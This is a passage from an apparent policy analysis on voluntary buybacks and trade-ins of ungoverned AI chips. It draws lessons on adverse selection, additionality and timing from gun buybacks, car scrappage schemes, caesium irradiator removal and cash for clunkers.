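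A compulsory buyback in the United States or Europe would also not reach chips smuggled into China, because their owners are outside those governments' authority. China's government could order its own companies to surrender the chips, and might do so under a treaty that also bound the United States. Without such a treaty, it has little reason to, because American export rules make those chips hard to replace.

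## Voluntary offers: which units owners choose to give up

When the law doesn't require owners to give up their chips, they will hand in only those they value at less than the offer. If every owner gets the same offer, the chips handed in are the ones their owners value least, which tend to be idle, broken or obsolete. Economists call this adverse selection. A government can therefore collect many chips and still leave most of the danger in place.

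### A flat price for 100 chips

Suppose a country has 100 ungoverned chips. The numbers below are invented. A chip's risk weight is the danger it adds relative to a chip in ordinary use, which has a weight of 1.

| Chips | Number | Worth to the owner | Risk weight of each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 40 | $2,000 | 0.1 | 4 |
| In ordinary use | 40 | $15,000 | 1 | 40 |
| Held by owners who prize being ungoverned | 20 | $40,000 | 5 | 100 |

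If the government offers $10,000 a chip, only the owners of idle chips sell. It pays $400,000 for 40 chips and removes 4 of the 144 points of risk, or 2.8%. At $20,000, owners of chips in ordinary use sell too, so the government pays $1.6 million for 80 chips and removes 30.6% of the risk. A quarter of that money is the extra $10,000 for each idle chip, whose owner would have sold at the lower price. The last 20 chips carry more than two-thirds of the risk, and their owners would sell only if the flat offer exceeded $40,000 a chip. Buying all 100 chips at $41,000 each would cost $4.1 million.

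In symbols, if chip i is worth Wᵢ to its owner and has risk weight rᵢ, an offer of m removes the share

R(m) = (sum of rᵢ over chips with Wᵢ < m) / (sum of rᵢ over all chips)

Dividing R by coverage, the share of chips collected, shows how dangerous the average surrendered chip is compared with the average chip overall. A ratio of 1 means they are equally dangerous. In the example, the ratio is 0.07 for a $10,000 offer and 0.38 for a $20,000 offer.

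A flat price does this only when the chips that owners value most are also the most dangerous. If all 100 chips had the same risk weight, the $10,000 offer would remove 40% of the risk. The link is strong in the example because some owners want to avoid monitoring, so they value their chips for the same reason that officials want to collect them.

The low weight on idle chips is debatable because they may not stay idle. If one in five would otherwise end up with the most dangerous kind of owner, the weight on an idle chip should be a fifth of 5, or 1, and the $10,000 offer would remove 22% of the risk instead of 2.8%. This is the strongest argument for buying unused hardware, but it assumes that the dangerous buyer couldn't get another chip elsewhere, which is unlikely while brokers sell used ones openly.

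### American city gun buybacks

American cities have bought guns at flat prices since Baltimore tried it in 1974. *Missing the target*, by Kuhn, Nie and colleagues, compares 941 handguns surrendered in Milwaukee County between 1994 and 1996 with 369 handguns used in Milwaukee homicides between 1994 and 1997, and 125 from suicides.

Two-thirds of the guns used in homicides were semi-automatic pistols, compared with one-third of the surrendered guns. Fewer than a quarter of the surrendered handguns were of the larger calibres, which made up about three-quarters of the homicide guns. Companies no longer in business had made 15% of the surrendered handguns but only 7% of those involved in deaths. Guns used in suicides were closer to the surrendered ones in type, though not in calibre.

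The comparison shows that the buyback collected different guns from those used in murders, but not that owners held back their better ones, because it leaves out the handguns that stayed in Milwaukee homes. If most of those were also old and small, owners handed in a representative sample of what they had, and the mismatch arose because murderers choose unusual guns.

Surveys of sellers give more direct evidence of that. Ferrazares and colleagues cite one in which about a quarter of participants said that their guns were not in good working order, and others in which more than half still had another gun at home. Sellers had received more than half of the guns as gifts or inheritances rather than buying them. In one study 59% of participants were over 55, an age at which few people commit gun crimes, and participants typically lived outside the city and earned well above the national average.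 Buybacks paid from $25 to $450, while even a used gun can easily cost more than $500, so anyone with a good gun could get more for it at a shop.

The economists also tested whether gun buybacks reduced crime. Using newspapers and city records, they found 339 buybacks in 277 cities between 1991 and 2015. Their main analysis used monthly data from 245 police forces that each served at least 50,000 people. Of the cities these forces covered, 43 had held a total of 94 buybacks. The economists compared the change in gun crime after each buyback with the change over the same months in cities that had not held one, controlling for population, income, policing and gun laws.

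Gun crime didn't fall after the buybacks. In the 2025 journal version, Ferrazares and colleagues rule out, with 95% confidence, a drop of more than 1.2% in the following year. Bigger buybacks did no better than small ones, and gun homicides and suicides didn't fall either. In separate comparisons for each of 37 cities, only four showed a significant fall in any year, and 12 showed a significant rise. Gun crime seemed to rise by about 7% in the first two months, but the increase was not statistically significant under a stricter test.

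These results are weaker evidence of adverse selection than they look, because the schemes were tiny. Charbonneau (2023) points out in *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, that real effects could go undetected when people hand in so few guns. The average buyback collected 14 guns for every 10,000 people in the county. Americans own about 12,000 guns per 10,000 people, so a typical scheme removed roughly 0.12% of local guns. Even if those guns had been as likely to be used in crime as the rest, gun crime might have fallen by about 0.12%, a tenth of the smallest drop the study could have detected.

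A voluntary chip scheme could easily be as small, since 20,000 chips from a stock of 20 million would be 0.1%. Officials would have to judge the scheme by examining the chips owners turned in.

### Old cars in Delaware and California

Car schemes give a better measure of adverse selection, because researchers can estimate how much pollution a car would have caused if its owner had kept it. In 1992 a power company, US Generating, decided to buy and scrap 125 pre-1980 cars at $500 each to offset the pollution from carrying coal to one of its plants. It first wrote to the owners of 1,034 cars that had failed the state's emissions test even after repairs and were on the road under a waiver. Only 60 sold. The company then wrote to about 3,000 randomly chosen owners of pre-1980 cars and bought another 65.

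Economists used the company's offer to study which owners accept. In *Determinants of Participation in Accelerated Vehicle-Retirement Programs*, Alberini, Harrington and McConnell (1995) modelled an owner's decision to keep or scrap an old car and used data from a scrapping scheme to estimate who takes part. Their *Estimating an Emissions Supply Function from Accelerated Vehicle Retirement Programs* (1996) relates the price an owner would accept to the years the car had left. The team surveyed both owners who had taken the $500 and owners who had refused it, which few evaluations of buybacks do, and asked both groups for the lowest price they would accept.

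*Will Speeding the Retirement of Old Cars Improve Air Quality?*, an earlier Resources article by members of the team, estimates that cars sold for $500 would have lasted about 1.7 more years, while the average pre-1980 car had 4.2 years left. Sellers drove their cars at least as far each year as the owners who refused, so the offer drew cars with less life left rather than cars that were driven less.

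| Offer | Share of pre-1980 cars sold | Years the sold cars had left | Share of all remaining car-years removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 4.3% | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| $700 (estimate) | 13% | 2.1 | 6.5% |

The last column multiplies the share of cars by their remaining life and divides by 4.2. Raising the price by 40% would have tripled the number of cars and nearly quadrupled the driving removed, so the higher offer would also have brought in cars with longer remaining lives on average. The 4.3% may be too high, since 65 sales from about 3,000 letters is only 2.2%.

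Writing to the owners of the dirtiest cars made it less expensive to cut pollution. Cars on waivers gave off about 60% more hydrocarbons, a cause of smog, than the others. Removing a ton of hydrocarbons by buying those cars cost a little over $4,000, compared with about $6,000 in a scheme open to any pre-1980 car. But even among their owners, fewer than 6% accepted the $500.

The San Francisco Bay Area has run a much larger scheme since 1996. Access' *Scrapping Old Cars* reports that the transport researcher Jennifer Dill surveyed more than 1,200 people who had sold their cars to it for $500, and found that they had driven those cars less than the average Californian driver. Households with incomes of $30,000 or less took part the most, but the most heavily used cars stayed on the road. Dill's explanation is that people who depend on an old car cannot replace it for $500. Sellers who bought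 a replacement paid a median of $4,500.

Many sellers also cared more about avoiding trouble than about the money. More than half thought they could have got more by advertising, with a median estimate of $600, and over a third said the scheme was an easy way to sell a car. This is a slightly different kind of adverse selection, in which the scheme attracted people who had already decided to get rid of a car and chose the scheme because it was convenient.

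Surveys rely on what people say about cars they no longer own. Sandler (2012), in *Clunkers or Junkers?*, instead used records of every emissions inspection in California to reconstruct how much people had driven the cars that one long-running local scheme retired. He then followed similar cars whose owners had kept them. Adverse selection was a problem throughout the scheme's life. Each dollar also bought less over time, because the eligible cars were wearing out.

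The same decline could occur in a long-running chip scheme. An A100 surrendered in 2030 will have fewer working years left than one surrendered in 2027, so its owner will be more willing to give it up. A government that renewed the same offer every year would receive more chips over time, but the count would be a less useful measure of the scheme's effect.

### Caesium irradiators in American hospitals

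One voluntary American scheme has collected nearly all the units it targeted. Hospitals treat donated blood with radiation before some transfusions so that the donor's cells do not attack the patient. Many did this with machines containing caesium-137, a radioactive material that a terrorist could use in a "dirty bomb". Since 2014 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, has offered to help owners switch to X-ray machines, which contain no radioactive material.

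According to Hirsch's *Office of Radiological Security* (2025), the US government removes and disposes of an owner's caesium blood irradiator free of charge, a service worth about $500,000, and refunds half the price of a replacement X-ray machine once it is working. By July 2025 it had removed, or signed contracts to remove, 91% of these irradiators in the country. NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026) put the figure at 94% in February. Congress set a voluntary goal of removing the rest by the end of 2027.

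Progress was slow. In 2020, six years in, Sandia National Laboratories, which signs the contracts with the hospitals, said just over 35% of blood and research irradiators had been replaced. By April 2026 the NNSA had removed every caesium irradiator from 13 states and territories, according to Nuclear News' *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026).

Take-up is high mainly because the old machine is a liability. The University of Connecticut's medical centre had three irradiators, and its radiation safety officer told UConn Today (*Irradiator Removal Saves Millions of Dollars While Making Campuses Safer*) that disposing of them without help would have cost about $580,000 each. In the earlier formula for an owner's reservation price, the resale value S is therefore deeply negative for an irradiator, while for a used H100 it is about $24,500. The centre also saved nearly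 $500,000 on two X-ray machines. It had stopped using the third irradiator, so the government took it away without replacing it.

Hospitals also don't need caesium in particular, since X-ray machines can treat blood too, so the owners who refuse to give up their caesium machines are probably not the most dangerous ones. If each machine holds a similar amount of caesium, removing 94% of the machines removes about 94% of the danger.

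Research laboratories have been slower, at 61% against 91% for blood irradiators on the same date, according to Hirsch. Some scientists may want results they can compare with years of earlier experiments on caesium machines, and Congress's goal covers only blood irradiators. Whichever reason matters more, the gap suggests that even a generous offer persuades fewer owners when the replacement is slightly worse for their purpose.

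Officials also knew whom to approach, because an American owner of a radioactive source needs a licence. The law quoted in the Southeast Compact Commission's *National Defense Authorization Act Continues NNSA Program re Voluntary Phasing Out* required a report to Congress on every caesium blood irradiator in the country, including the number, general location and type of user. It also required a method for deciding which to replace first, based on factors including the machine's age and any earlier security work. The NNSA could approach each owner on a list and keep going back to those who had refused.

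### Which chip owners would come forward

University laboratories look most like the hospitals. They keep inventories of their equipment, they are used to dealing with government agencies, and most of their work would run just as well on a governed chip. Many will have older, little-used chips. A university would probably accept free collection, certified wiping of its data and a contribution towards new hardware, and might care more about the wiping than about a difference of a few thousand dollars in the contribution.

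Small companies that gave up on building AI products are also likely sellers, as are dealers with loose A100 modules that few buyers can use. The first deliveries would probably be the least useful hardware in the country, much as people in Victoria handed in mostly rimfire rifles and shotguns.

Smugglers and their customers gain little from a scheme that asks for names, because coming forward would mean admitting to a crime or at least identifying the person who supplied the chips. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents are in China illegally. If these all fall within the roughly one million that analysts may never account for, and none of their holders took part, a voluntary scheme could collect at most about a third of that million.

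Scher and colleagues rate compensation as most useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which include both university laboratories and hidden projects. Payments would work well on the laboratories but badly on the hidden projects. Their plan also bans undeclared clusters, and without that ban the same payments should be much less effective.

Voluntary offers can still help inspectors by leaving fewer owners to check. In the example of 100 chips, 20 belong to owners who prize being ungoverned. Those owners hold a third of the 60 chips left after the $10,000 offer, and all of the chips left after the $20,000 offer. If officials had a list of owners, as the NNSA did, they would then know where to look. An innocent owner might also refuse, out of distrust or because the chips were in use, so officials should respond to a refusal with a visit, not an accusation. There is no such list for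 smuggled chips, so nobody would notice if their owners refused.

### Function tests and tests of use

The simplest remedy is to refuse units that no longer work, as the Bay Area's car retirement scheme does. Under the Bay Area Air District's *Vehicle Status and Requirements*, the owner must drive the car to the scrapyard, and it must start with its own key without a booster battery or starting fluid. It must have its doors, windscreen, driver's seat and working pedals. The owner must also have kept it registered in the area for the previous 24 months, with only short gaps. The Bay Area Air District (2025) reports that the scheme has retired more than 95,000 cars since 1996.

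A chip that passes a function test may still have sat unused for the past year, so a chip scheme would also need a test of use. Two years of electricity bills or rental records, for example, would serve the purpose that registration serves for cars. For the 100 chips, restricting the $20,000 offer to those in regular use would halve the cost to $800,000 and reduce the share of risk removed from 30.6% to 27.8%. An owner could fake use by switching on idle chips. Two years of power for one H100 would cost about $1,200, plus space and cooling, which is little compared with a $20,000 payment, so the records would have to cover a period before the announcement.

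Such tests save money on harmless chips, but they don't attract dangerous ones and can exclude them. The Bay Area scheme rejects any car that is on the road under an emissions waiver, the kind of car that US Generating set out to buy in Delaware. Access explains that the owner of a car that fails its emissions test should repair it, so the credit for cleaner air belongs to the testing programme. Requiring two years of records would exclude holders of smuggled chips, as would requiring strict proof of ownership.

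### Paying more for complete clusters

A government could instead pay more for the chips that pose the most risk. The economist Joshua Linn argues in Resources' *Cash for Clunkers 2.0* that payments for old cars should rise with the pollution each car would still emit, based on its class, age, emissions rate and, above all, odometer reading. If officials could tell the owners of the 100 chips apart, they could offer $3,000, $16,000 or $41,000 per chip, depending on the owner, and collect every chip for $1.58 million. The flat $20,000 offer costs slightly more and collects only 30.6% of the risk.

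Officials can't tell the owners apart, because every owner would claim to be in the $41,000 group. They need a sign of danger that owners can't easily fake. A complete cluster is a reasonable choice, because 16 chips with fast network links can train a model together, while the same chips in 16 different offices mostly can't.

Suppose all 20 of the most dangerous chips are in clusters, along with half of the chips in ordinary use, and the government pays $41,000 for a chip in a cluster and $20,000 for any other. It would buy every chip for $2.84 million, compared with $4.1 million at a flat price. The saving shrinks as more ordinary owners have clusters, and cloud companies keep nearly all of their chips in clusters.

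The higher price would also tempt brokers to build clusters just to sell them. A broker who bought 16 loose chips at $20,000 each and wired them together would gain $336,000, less the cost of servers and cabling. Officials could ask for logs showing that the chips had worked together for a year, but owners of secret clusters would be the least willing to provide them. A premium no larger than the cost of assembling a cluster would remove the broker's profit but persuade fewer of the owners who matter.

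Some owners won't sell at any price. A group that needs its cluster for a secret project would have to give up the project if it sold the chips, and if a government is funding the project, that government can probably outbid the scheme.

### Anonymity

Anonymity removes one reason for owners to avoid a buyback. Reuter and Mouzos explain that in American gun buybacks the police may check whether a surrendered gun was used in a crime, but they don't use the gun, through fingerprints for example, to pursue the person who brought it in. Baltimore's 1974 scheme asked no questions and accepted any kind of gun. It collected about 13,500 guns, including some 8,400 handguns. Yet according to reports at the time, sellers feared that their guns would be stolen or used in anger, which are concerns typical of careful owners. Homicides and gun assaults rose by more than half afterwards, though the cause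 is unclear.

Boston took the opposite approach in 2006. People had to prove that they lived in the city, and the organisers focused collection points and advertising on high-crime areas. They paid $200 a gun and collected 1,019 guns, all handguns. Shootings fell by 30% over the next four years, but the buyback was part of a wider campaign against gun violence, and its contribution is unknown. Boston's choice of place and type of gun seems to have mattered more than whether it required proof of residency.

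Chips are harder to surrender anonymously than guns. The factory key that proves an H100 is genuine also identifies the individual chip, which the manufacturer's sales records link to its first buyer. Holders would have to trust officials not to trace the chip, even though doing so could expose a smuggling route and officials would have a strong reason to try. Officials could promise to pursue only the exporters, but the exporters might work out who had surrendered the chip.

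The payment is also traceable. American cities buying back guns pay a few hundred dollars in cash or grocery vouchers. Sixteen H100s at $26,000 each come to $416,000, and a bank will not accept that much from an unnamed customer without asking where it came from. A lawyer could deliver the chips and collect the money without naming the client to officials, but the lawyer and the bank would still know who the client was. Someone with a few smuggled chips would often find it easier to sell to a grey-market dealer who already knows the business.

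## Retirements that would have happened anyway: cash for clunkers

Some owners who take a payment would have given up the old unit anyway, so paying them adds no retirements. Economists call the share of retirements that would not have happened without the payment "additionality". The best-studied case is the 2009 American car trade-in program known as "cash for clunkers". Several teams of economists have estimated how many of its buyers traded in a car only because of the payment, and they disagree for reasons that also matter for chips.

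### How the scheme worked

Congress passed the law in June 2009, during a deep recession, to help car makers and cut fuel use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ran the scheme and describes its rules and results in *Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Act of 2009* (2009). An old vehicle qualified if it could be driven, was less than 25 years old, had an official fuel economy of 18 miles per gallon or less, and had been kept registered and insured by its owner for the previous year. The new vehicle had to have a list price of no more than $45,000, and a new passenger car had to do at least 22 miles per gallon. The discount was $3,500 if the new car did 4 to 9 miles per gallon more than the old vehicle, and $4,500 if it did at least 10 more. The fuel economy requirements for trucks were less strict.

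After hearing from officials in Germany, Texas and California, who had run similar schemes, the agency worried that old cars would return to the road. It therefore made dealers ruin each engine by draining the oil, pouring in a sodium silicate solution and running the engine briefly. A scrapyard then had 180 days to crush or shred the vehicle.

The agency had planned for at most 250,000 trades over four months. Dealers entered more than 100,000 in the first week. Congress tripled the $1 billion budget on 7 August, and the scheme closed on 24 August. It paid for 677,842 trades at an average of $4,209, or $2.85 billion in all, and cost about $100 million to run. Reviewers rejected more than 90% of the early claims because dealers had left out documents, and by September more than 7,000 people were checking paperwork.

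### How many buyers needed the voucher

The official estimate of how many sales cash for clunkers caused came from a questionnaire that dealers gave to buyers. Only 12% said they would have traded in a vehicle that month without the voucher, so the agency credited the scheme with the other 88%, or about 598,000 sales. Buyers who would have traded in later expected to wait 2.87 years on average.

There are good reasons to doubt these figures. The agency received usable forms from only 21% of buyers, and some dealers apparently never offered the form. *Auto Industry* (2010), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the agency had been too rushed to follow some generally accepted survey practices. Buyers who had just received $4,209 may also have wanted to believe that the money had changed their plans.

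Mian and Sufi (2012), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, compared car purchases in American cities that had many eligible clunkers in 2008 with purchases in cities that had few and so were barely affected by the scheme. They estimated that the scheme caused 370,000 extra sales in July and August 2009, equal to 55% of the trade-ins, so 45% of buyers would have bought a car in those months anyway. In their 2010 working paper of the same name, which covered 957 cities, they found that almost all of the extra sales had been offset by March 2010, because cities with many clunkers bought fewer cars in the months after the scheme.

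*Evaluating "Cash-for-Clunkers"* (Li, Linn and Spiller, 2013) used Canada as a comparison, because it had a similar car market and no such scheme that summer, and also estimated about 370,000 extra sales. An early version by Li and colleagues estimated 390,000 extra sales for July and August but only 250,000 for June to December, which shows how quickly the gain faded.

The closest comparison is *Cash for Corollas* (Hoekstra, Puller and West, 2017), which used Texas records of every household's vehicles and new-car purchases. A household whose oldest vehicle got 18 miles per gallon could get a voucher, and one whose oldest vehicle got 19 generally could not. These households should otherwise be much alike, so the voucher probably explains any jump in purchases between them. Nearly 60% of the households that used a voucher would have bought a new car during the two-month program anyway. Households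 without vouchers had caught up by the following spring, so the other voucher users had bought at most eight months early.

The table adds an estimate by the economists Copeland and Kahn, who compared sales of eligible and ineligible models.

| Study | Comparison | Would have bought then anyway | Time until the extra sales were gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's survey | Buyers' own answers | 12% | 2.87 years on average |
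| Copeland and Kahn | Eligible and ineligible models | 33% | 7 months |
| Li and colleagues | The United States and Canada | 45% | 6 months |
| Mian and Sufi | Cities with many clunkers and with few | 45% | most within 10 months |
| Hoekstra and colleagues | Texans just above and below the cut-off | nearly 60% | 8 months |

Hoekstra and colleagues give Mian and Sufi's figure as 55%, but Gayer and Parker (2013), in *Cash for Clunkers*, a review for the Brookings Institution, interpret that as the share of sales the scheme caused.

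Each comparison has a weakness. Copeland and Kahn's low figure may include people who were going to buy a car anyway and switched from an ineligible model to an eligible one. The Canadian comparison assumes the two markets would have moved together without the scheme, in a year when the US government was rescuing General Motors and Chrysler. Mian and Sufi treat the cities with the fewest clunkers as unaffected, so they would miss any effect the scheme had everywhere.

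The Texan estimate is the most convincing for the households it describes, but they are not typical of the scheme. To earn the larger voucher, someone whose old car did 18 miles per gallon had to buy one that did 28, while someone whose old car did 14 needed one that did only 24. Owners of the least efficient cars had more to gain, so more of them probably bought because of the scheme. Around 45% is a reasonable estimate of the share for the whole country, and none of the comparisons supports the official 12%.

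The voucher also changed which cars people bought. Hoekstra and colleagues found that buyers chose smaller models to meet the fuel rule and spent about $7,600 less per car than they otherwise would have. The most popular choice was the Toyota Corolla. The scheme had added no sales by the following spring, so its $3 billion of public money lowered spending on new cars by about $5 billion. A chip trade-in that restricts owners to certain governed models could also reduce a chipmaker's income, which might make the chipmaker less willing to help pay for it.

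### When the old car would have left the road

These studies measure when people bought new cars, but the environmental benefit depends on when the old cars would have stopped running. Suppose a Texan would have bought a new car in August 2009 without any help. In an ordinary year, the dealer would have resold the old car, and somebody else would have driven it for several more years. Under the scheme, the dealer destroyed it, so the voucher took an old car off the road early even though it didn't add a sale.

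Knittel (2009), in *The Implied Cost of Carbon Dioxide under the Cash for Clunkers Program*, made the calculation that way round. He assumed that people would drive both the old and the new car 12,000 miles a year. At 16.3 miles per gallon the old car burns 736 gallons a year, and at 24.8 the new one burns 484. A gallon gives off about 20 pounds of carbon dioxide, so the trade saves roughly 2.5 tons a year for as long as the old car would have lasted. If the old car would have lasted T years, the cost per ton is

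$4,200 / (2.52 × T)

That comes to $556 a ton for three years, $416 for four and $333 for five. The four-year figure falls to $365 if the scheme is also credited with cutting other pollutants, and to $237 under the most favourable assumptions. At the time, the Congressional Budget Office expected permits under a proposed climate law to cost $28 a ton.

The cost per ton depends almost entirely on T, the number of years a clunker would have stayed on the road. Official survival tables imply that a 13-year-old car would last another 3.5 years and a truck of that age another 7.5. Old vehicles are driven less, though, and Knittel judged that the average clunker had about four years of 12,000-mile driving left. NHTSA's report puts the remaining life at nine or ten years, which is hard to reconcile with those tables. T could be lower than Knittel's figure, because owners tend to hand in the vehicles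 with the least life left. If the 2009 cars had had only 1.7 years left, like those sold in the Delaware scheme, each ton would have cost about $980. But the 2009 offer was much larger than Delaware's, so it probably drew cars with more life left.

The cost estimate also depends on how much people drove. In the official survey, buyers said they had driven their old vehicle an average of 9,412 miles in the past year. Using that figure for both cars raises Knittel's four-year cost from $416 to about $530.

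Li and colleagues estimated a much lower cost, $91 to $288 a ton, also after allowing for other pollutants. They estimated that the scheme would save between 9 million and 28.4 million tons, or 13 to 42 tons per trade, compared with 7.6 to 12.6 tons per trade under Knittel's assumptions. At 2.5 tons a year, saving 42 tons would take nearly 17 years, far longer than a 14-year-old car is likely to last. The upper end of their range must therefore include savings from something besides early retirement, presumably the lasting savings from families who switched to small cars but would otherwise have always driven large trucks.

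Some families switched from larger vehicles to cars. About 85% of the vehicles handed in were trucks, vans or sport utility vehicles, while 59% of the new ones were passenger cars. But the Texan comparison suggests the lasting gain in fuel economy was modest. The new vehicles got about 9 miles per gallon more than the clunkers, though only 3 more than the vehicles the same people would otherwise have bought. Hoekstra and colleagues valued the environmental benefit at $253 per voucher, about six cents for each dollar spent.

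The same reasoning applies to chip trade-ins. Once a law requires every new chip to have a governance mechanism, an owner who replaces an old chip will get a governed one with or without a subsidy. The scheme's only added benefit is then removing the old chip sooner.

### Counting in chip-years

The benefit of paying an owner to retire a chip is the time by which the payment brings retirement forward. This can be measured in chip-years, where one chip-year is one ungoverned chip out of service for one year in which it would otherwise have run. Retiring a chip with two years of service left removes two chip-years, whether the owner receives $5,000 or $50,000. A higher payment can attract other chips with longer remaining lives, but it doesn't increase the benefit of retiring that chip.

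A buyback should be credited with all the years that anyone would have kept running the chip. Paying an owner who was about to sell an old chip to a smaller company is therefore worthwhile, because the smaller company would have run it. The same applies to a traded-in car that would otherwise have gone to another driver. Officials would be making a mistake if they paid only owners who were not planning to upgrade.

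Suppose a government pays $5,000 each for 1,000 old A100s. The figures are invented.

| What the owner would otherwise have done | Chips | Chip-years removed by each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapped it after six months | 400 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Sold it to someone who would run it for three years | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| Kept running it for three years | 300 | 3 | 900 |

The government spends $5 million and removes 2,000 chip-years, at $2,500 each. Chips that would have run for three more years account for 90% of those chip-years. The other chips took 40% of the money and supplied only 10% of the chip-years, so turning them away would lower the cost to $1,667 per chip-year. Asking owners whether they had planned to get rid of the chip within the year would overstate the waste, because 70% would say yes.

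Because an A100 is slower than an H100, the example removes only a little over 600 years of computing in H100-equivalents.

It is hard to tell which owners would have kept their chips running for years, because every owner gains by claiming they would have. The car studies suggest a way to find out afterwards. If a scheme accepted only chips made before a certain date, officials could check how many chips made in the weeks just after that date were still running two years later. That would show how long the surrendered chips made just before it would have lasted. Officials would need to start tracking the ineligible chips before the scheme opened, which NHTSA had no time to do for cars.

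### How long AI chips stay in service

The most quoted evidence on how long chips last comes from company accounts, which assume lives of five or six years. In January 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI. The same month, Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. Accountants use these figures to spread the cost of a purchase, and a company can keep running a server after its book value reaches zero. Michael Burry has complained that such lives are too long, but his complaint is about how fast chips lose value, and a chip that has lost nearly all its value can still run.

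Physical wear rarely ends a chip's life. At the replacement rate of 0.82% a year given earlier, 95% of H100s would still work after six years. Even at the often-cited rate of 9% a year, more than half would still work.

Old chip models stay in use for a long time. Microsoft stopped renting out one line of machines with Nvidia's V100 chip in September 2025, about eight years after the chip's launch. Cloud companies still rent out the A100, six years after its launch.

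What usually retires a chip is that it no longer earns more than it costs to run. If a chip brings in R a year, costs C a year to run, and its rent falls by a share d each year, it reaches that point after about

n = ln(R/C) / −ln(1 − d) years

The H100 in the earlier example brings in $18,100 a year and costs $5,000. An A100 at the middle of its rental range brings in about $9,000 and costs $3,000.

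| Chip | Rent falls 20% a year | Rent falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4.9 more years | 2.2 more years |
| H100 | 5.8 more years | 2.5 more years |

A chip's first owner may well stop using it sooner. The cloud company in the earlier example planned to rent out its H100 for three more years, but the chip would still earn nearly twice its running costs by then, so another company could take it over. Owners who are short of power will also replace their H100s early, and those chips will keep running if a buyer elsewhere has room for them. Rents rose in 2026, so even the slower decline may overstate how fast they will fall. A reasonable guess is that an H100 working today has three to six years left, and a chip from the newest generation has more.

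### Paying early or paying late

A chip's price falls as its remaining life shortens. The next table follows the H100 whose rent falls 20% a year through the six years before it stops covering its costs. The payment is the present value of the chip's remaining earnings, discounted at 12%, plus $2,000 for disruption. It starts higher than the $26,000 given earlier because that figure counted only three years of earnings.

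| When the government buys | Payment | Chip-years removed | Cost per chip-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $30,500 | 6 | $5,100 |
| In two years | $13,600 | 4 | $3,400 |
| In four years | $4,900 | 2 | $2,450 |
| In six years | about $2,000 | 0 | nothing removed |

It is better to compare each purchase date with the next than to choose by the last column. Waiting four years looks best there, but the chip will have run without governance for those four years, and the scheme can't recover them. Buying now instead of in two years costs an extra $16,900 and removes two more chip-years, at $8,450 each. Buying in two years instead of four costs an extra $8,700, or $4,350 for each additional chip-year. The first two years cost about twice as much because that is when the chip earns the most. Buying now therefore makes sense only if an ungoverned chip is about twice as dangerous in the next two years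 as in the two after that.

People who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about whether to wait, because they judge the danger differently. Better algorithms make an old chip's later years more dangerous, which favours waiting. But an H100 that a large cloud company holds today may belong to an unknown buyer in another country by 2029, which favours buying sooner. Anyone who expects the critical period for AI to come within two or three years will also see little use in buying chips cheaply afterwards. Scher and colleagues, with their 120-day deadline, plainly hold this view.

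Starting the buyback right away also has a practical problem. Until the law ensures that owners can buy only governed replacements, they can spend the money from an early sale on more ungoverned chips, and the chip-years in the table would not be real gains.

A compromise is to buy chips when their first owners replace them. The government would bid in the second-hand market like any dealer and pay only the resale price, about $24,500 for an H100, with nothing extra for disruption. If the next user would have run the chip for six years, each chip-year of use prevented would cost about $4,100. The government would also be buying the chip before it moved from a company that inspectors know to one they may not.

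### What happens when owners know a payment is coming

People had little time to delay a trade in anticipation of the car scheme. Mian and Sufi's working paper reports that Google searches for it were negligible until June 2009, when the president signed the law. Trades counted from 1 July. NHTSA acknowledged that some buyers might still have held back. Seasonally adjusted car sales fell by about 4% between May and June, then rose by 16% in July. That is consistent with a short delay, although sales were swinging widely that year anyway. The one-year registration rule also stopped people from buying a clunker just to trade it in.

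A chip scheme would probably take much longer to set up than cash for clunkers did, and owners would hear about it long before it opened. An owner who was going to scrap an old chip could shelve it and wait for the payment. That would waste public money without making anything more dangerous, but owners who kept their chips running while they waited would cause harm.

In its seventh year, the same H100 would bring in about $4,700 and cost $5,000 to run, so the owner would normally switch it off at the end of the sixth. But if the government announces at that point that in a year it will pay $4,900 for any chip still in regular use, the owner can run the chip for another year, lose about $300, and then collect the $4,900. The scheme then adds a year of ungoverned computing, and buying the chip prevents none, because without the scheme it would already have been switched off.

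The test of use, which is meant to keep out idle hardware, causes this problem. Accepting only records from before the announcement, as suggested earlier for faked use, solves it too, but does not stop owners from holding on to chips that already qualify.

The loss depends on how many owners delay retiring their chips to collect the payment. If owners turn in 1,000 chips, and 700 of those would otherwise have run for two more years, the buyback prevents 1,400 chip-years of use. If owners would have retired the other 300 a year earlier without the announcement, the buyback also adds 300 chip-years, so the net reduction is 1,100. An evaluator who multiplied all 1,000 chips by two years would report 2,000.

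The simplest defence is to open the scheme on the day it is announced, but rushing caused problems for the car scheme. The agency had 30 days to write the rules and build the payment system, which then kept failing under the load. A government could prepare quietly before the announcement, which is easier for an agency that already has the money and legal power than for one that needs Congress to vote for both.

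Once the scheme is open, a falling payment discourages owners from waiting if it falls fast enough. In the example, the payment for an H100 has to drop by about $800 a month in the first year to match the chip's loss of value. By the fourth year, $300 a month is enough. If officials cut the payment by only $500 a month at the start, an owner would earn more by continuing to rent out the chip and handing it in later. If rents rise, as they did in 2026, payments fixed in advance fall below what the chips are worth, and owners keep them.

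## What the replacement changes: refrigerator schemes and faster chips

A count of chip-years covers only the old chips a scheme retires. A trade-in also gives the owner a new chip, which usually does more work than the old one at a lower cost per task, so the owner may use it more, an effect economists call rebound. In a chip scheme, rebound includes any risk that returns because of what owners do with the replacement or the money. The best measurements of rebound come from household appliances.

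### Mexico's refrigerators and air conditioners

In March 2009 the Mexican government began paying households to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. A household had to hand over a working appliance at least ten years old and buy an efficient one of the same type. The shop that delivered the new appliance took the old one away, and recycling centres dismantled it. Households that used little electricity received about $140 and those with medium use about $80. Most could also borrow the rest of the price at a low interest rate. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2014), in *Cash for Coolers*, count 1.9 million participating households by 2012.

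The World Bank had forecast that a new refrigerator would save 481 kilowatt-hours a year and a new air conditioner 1,200. Both the bank and the consultancy McKinsey expected the replacements to pay for themselves through lower electricity bills.

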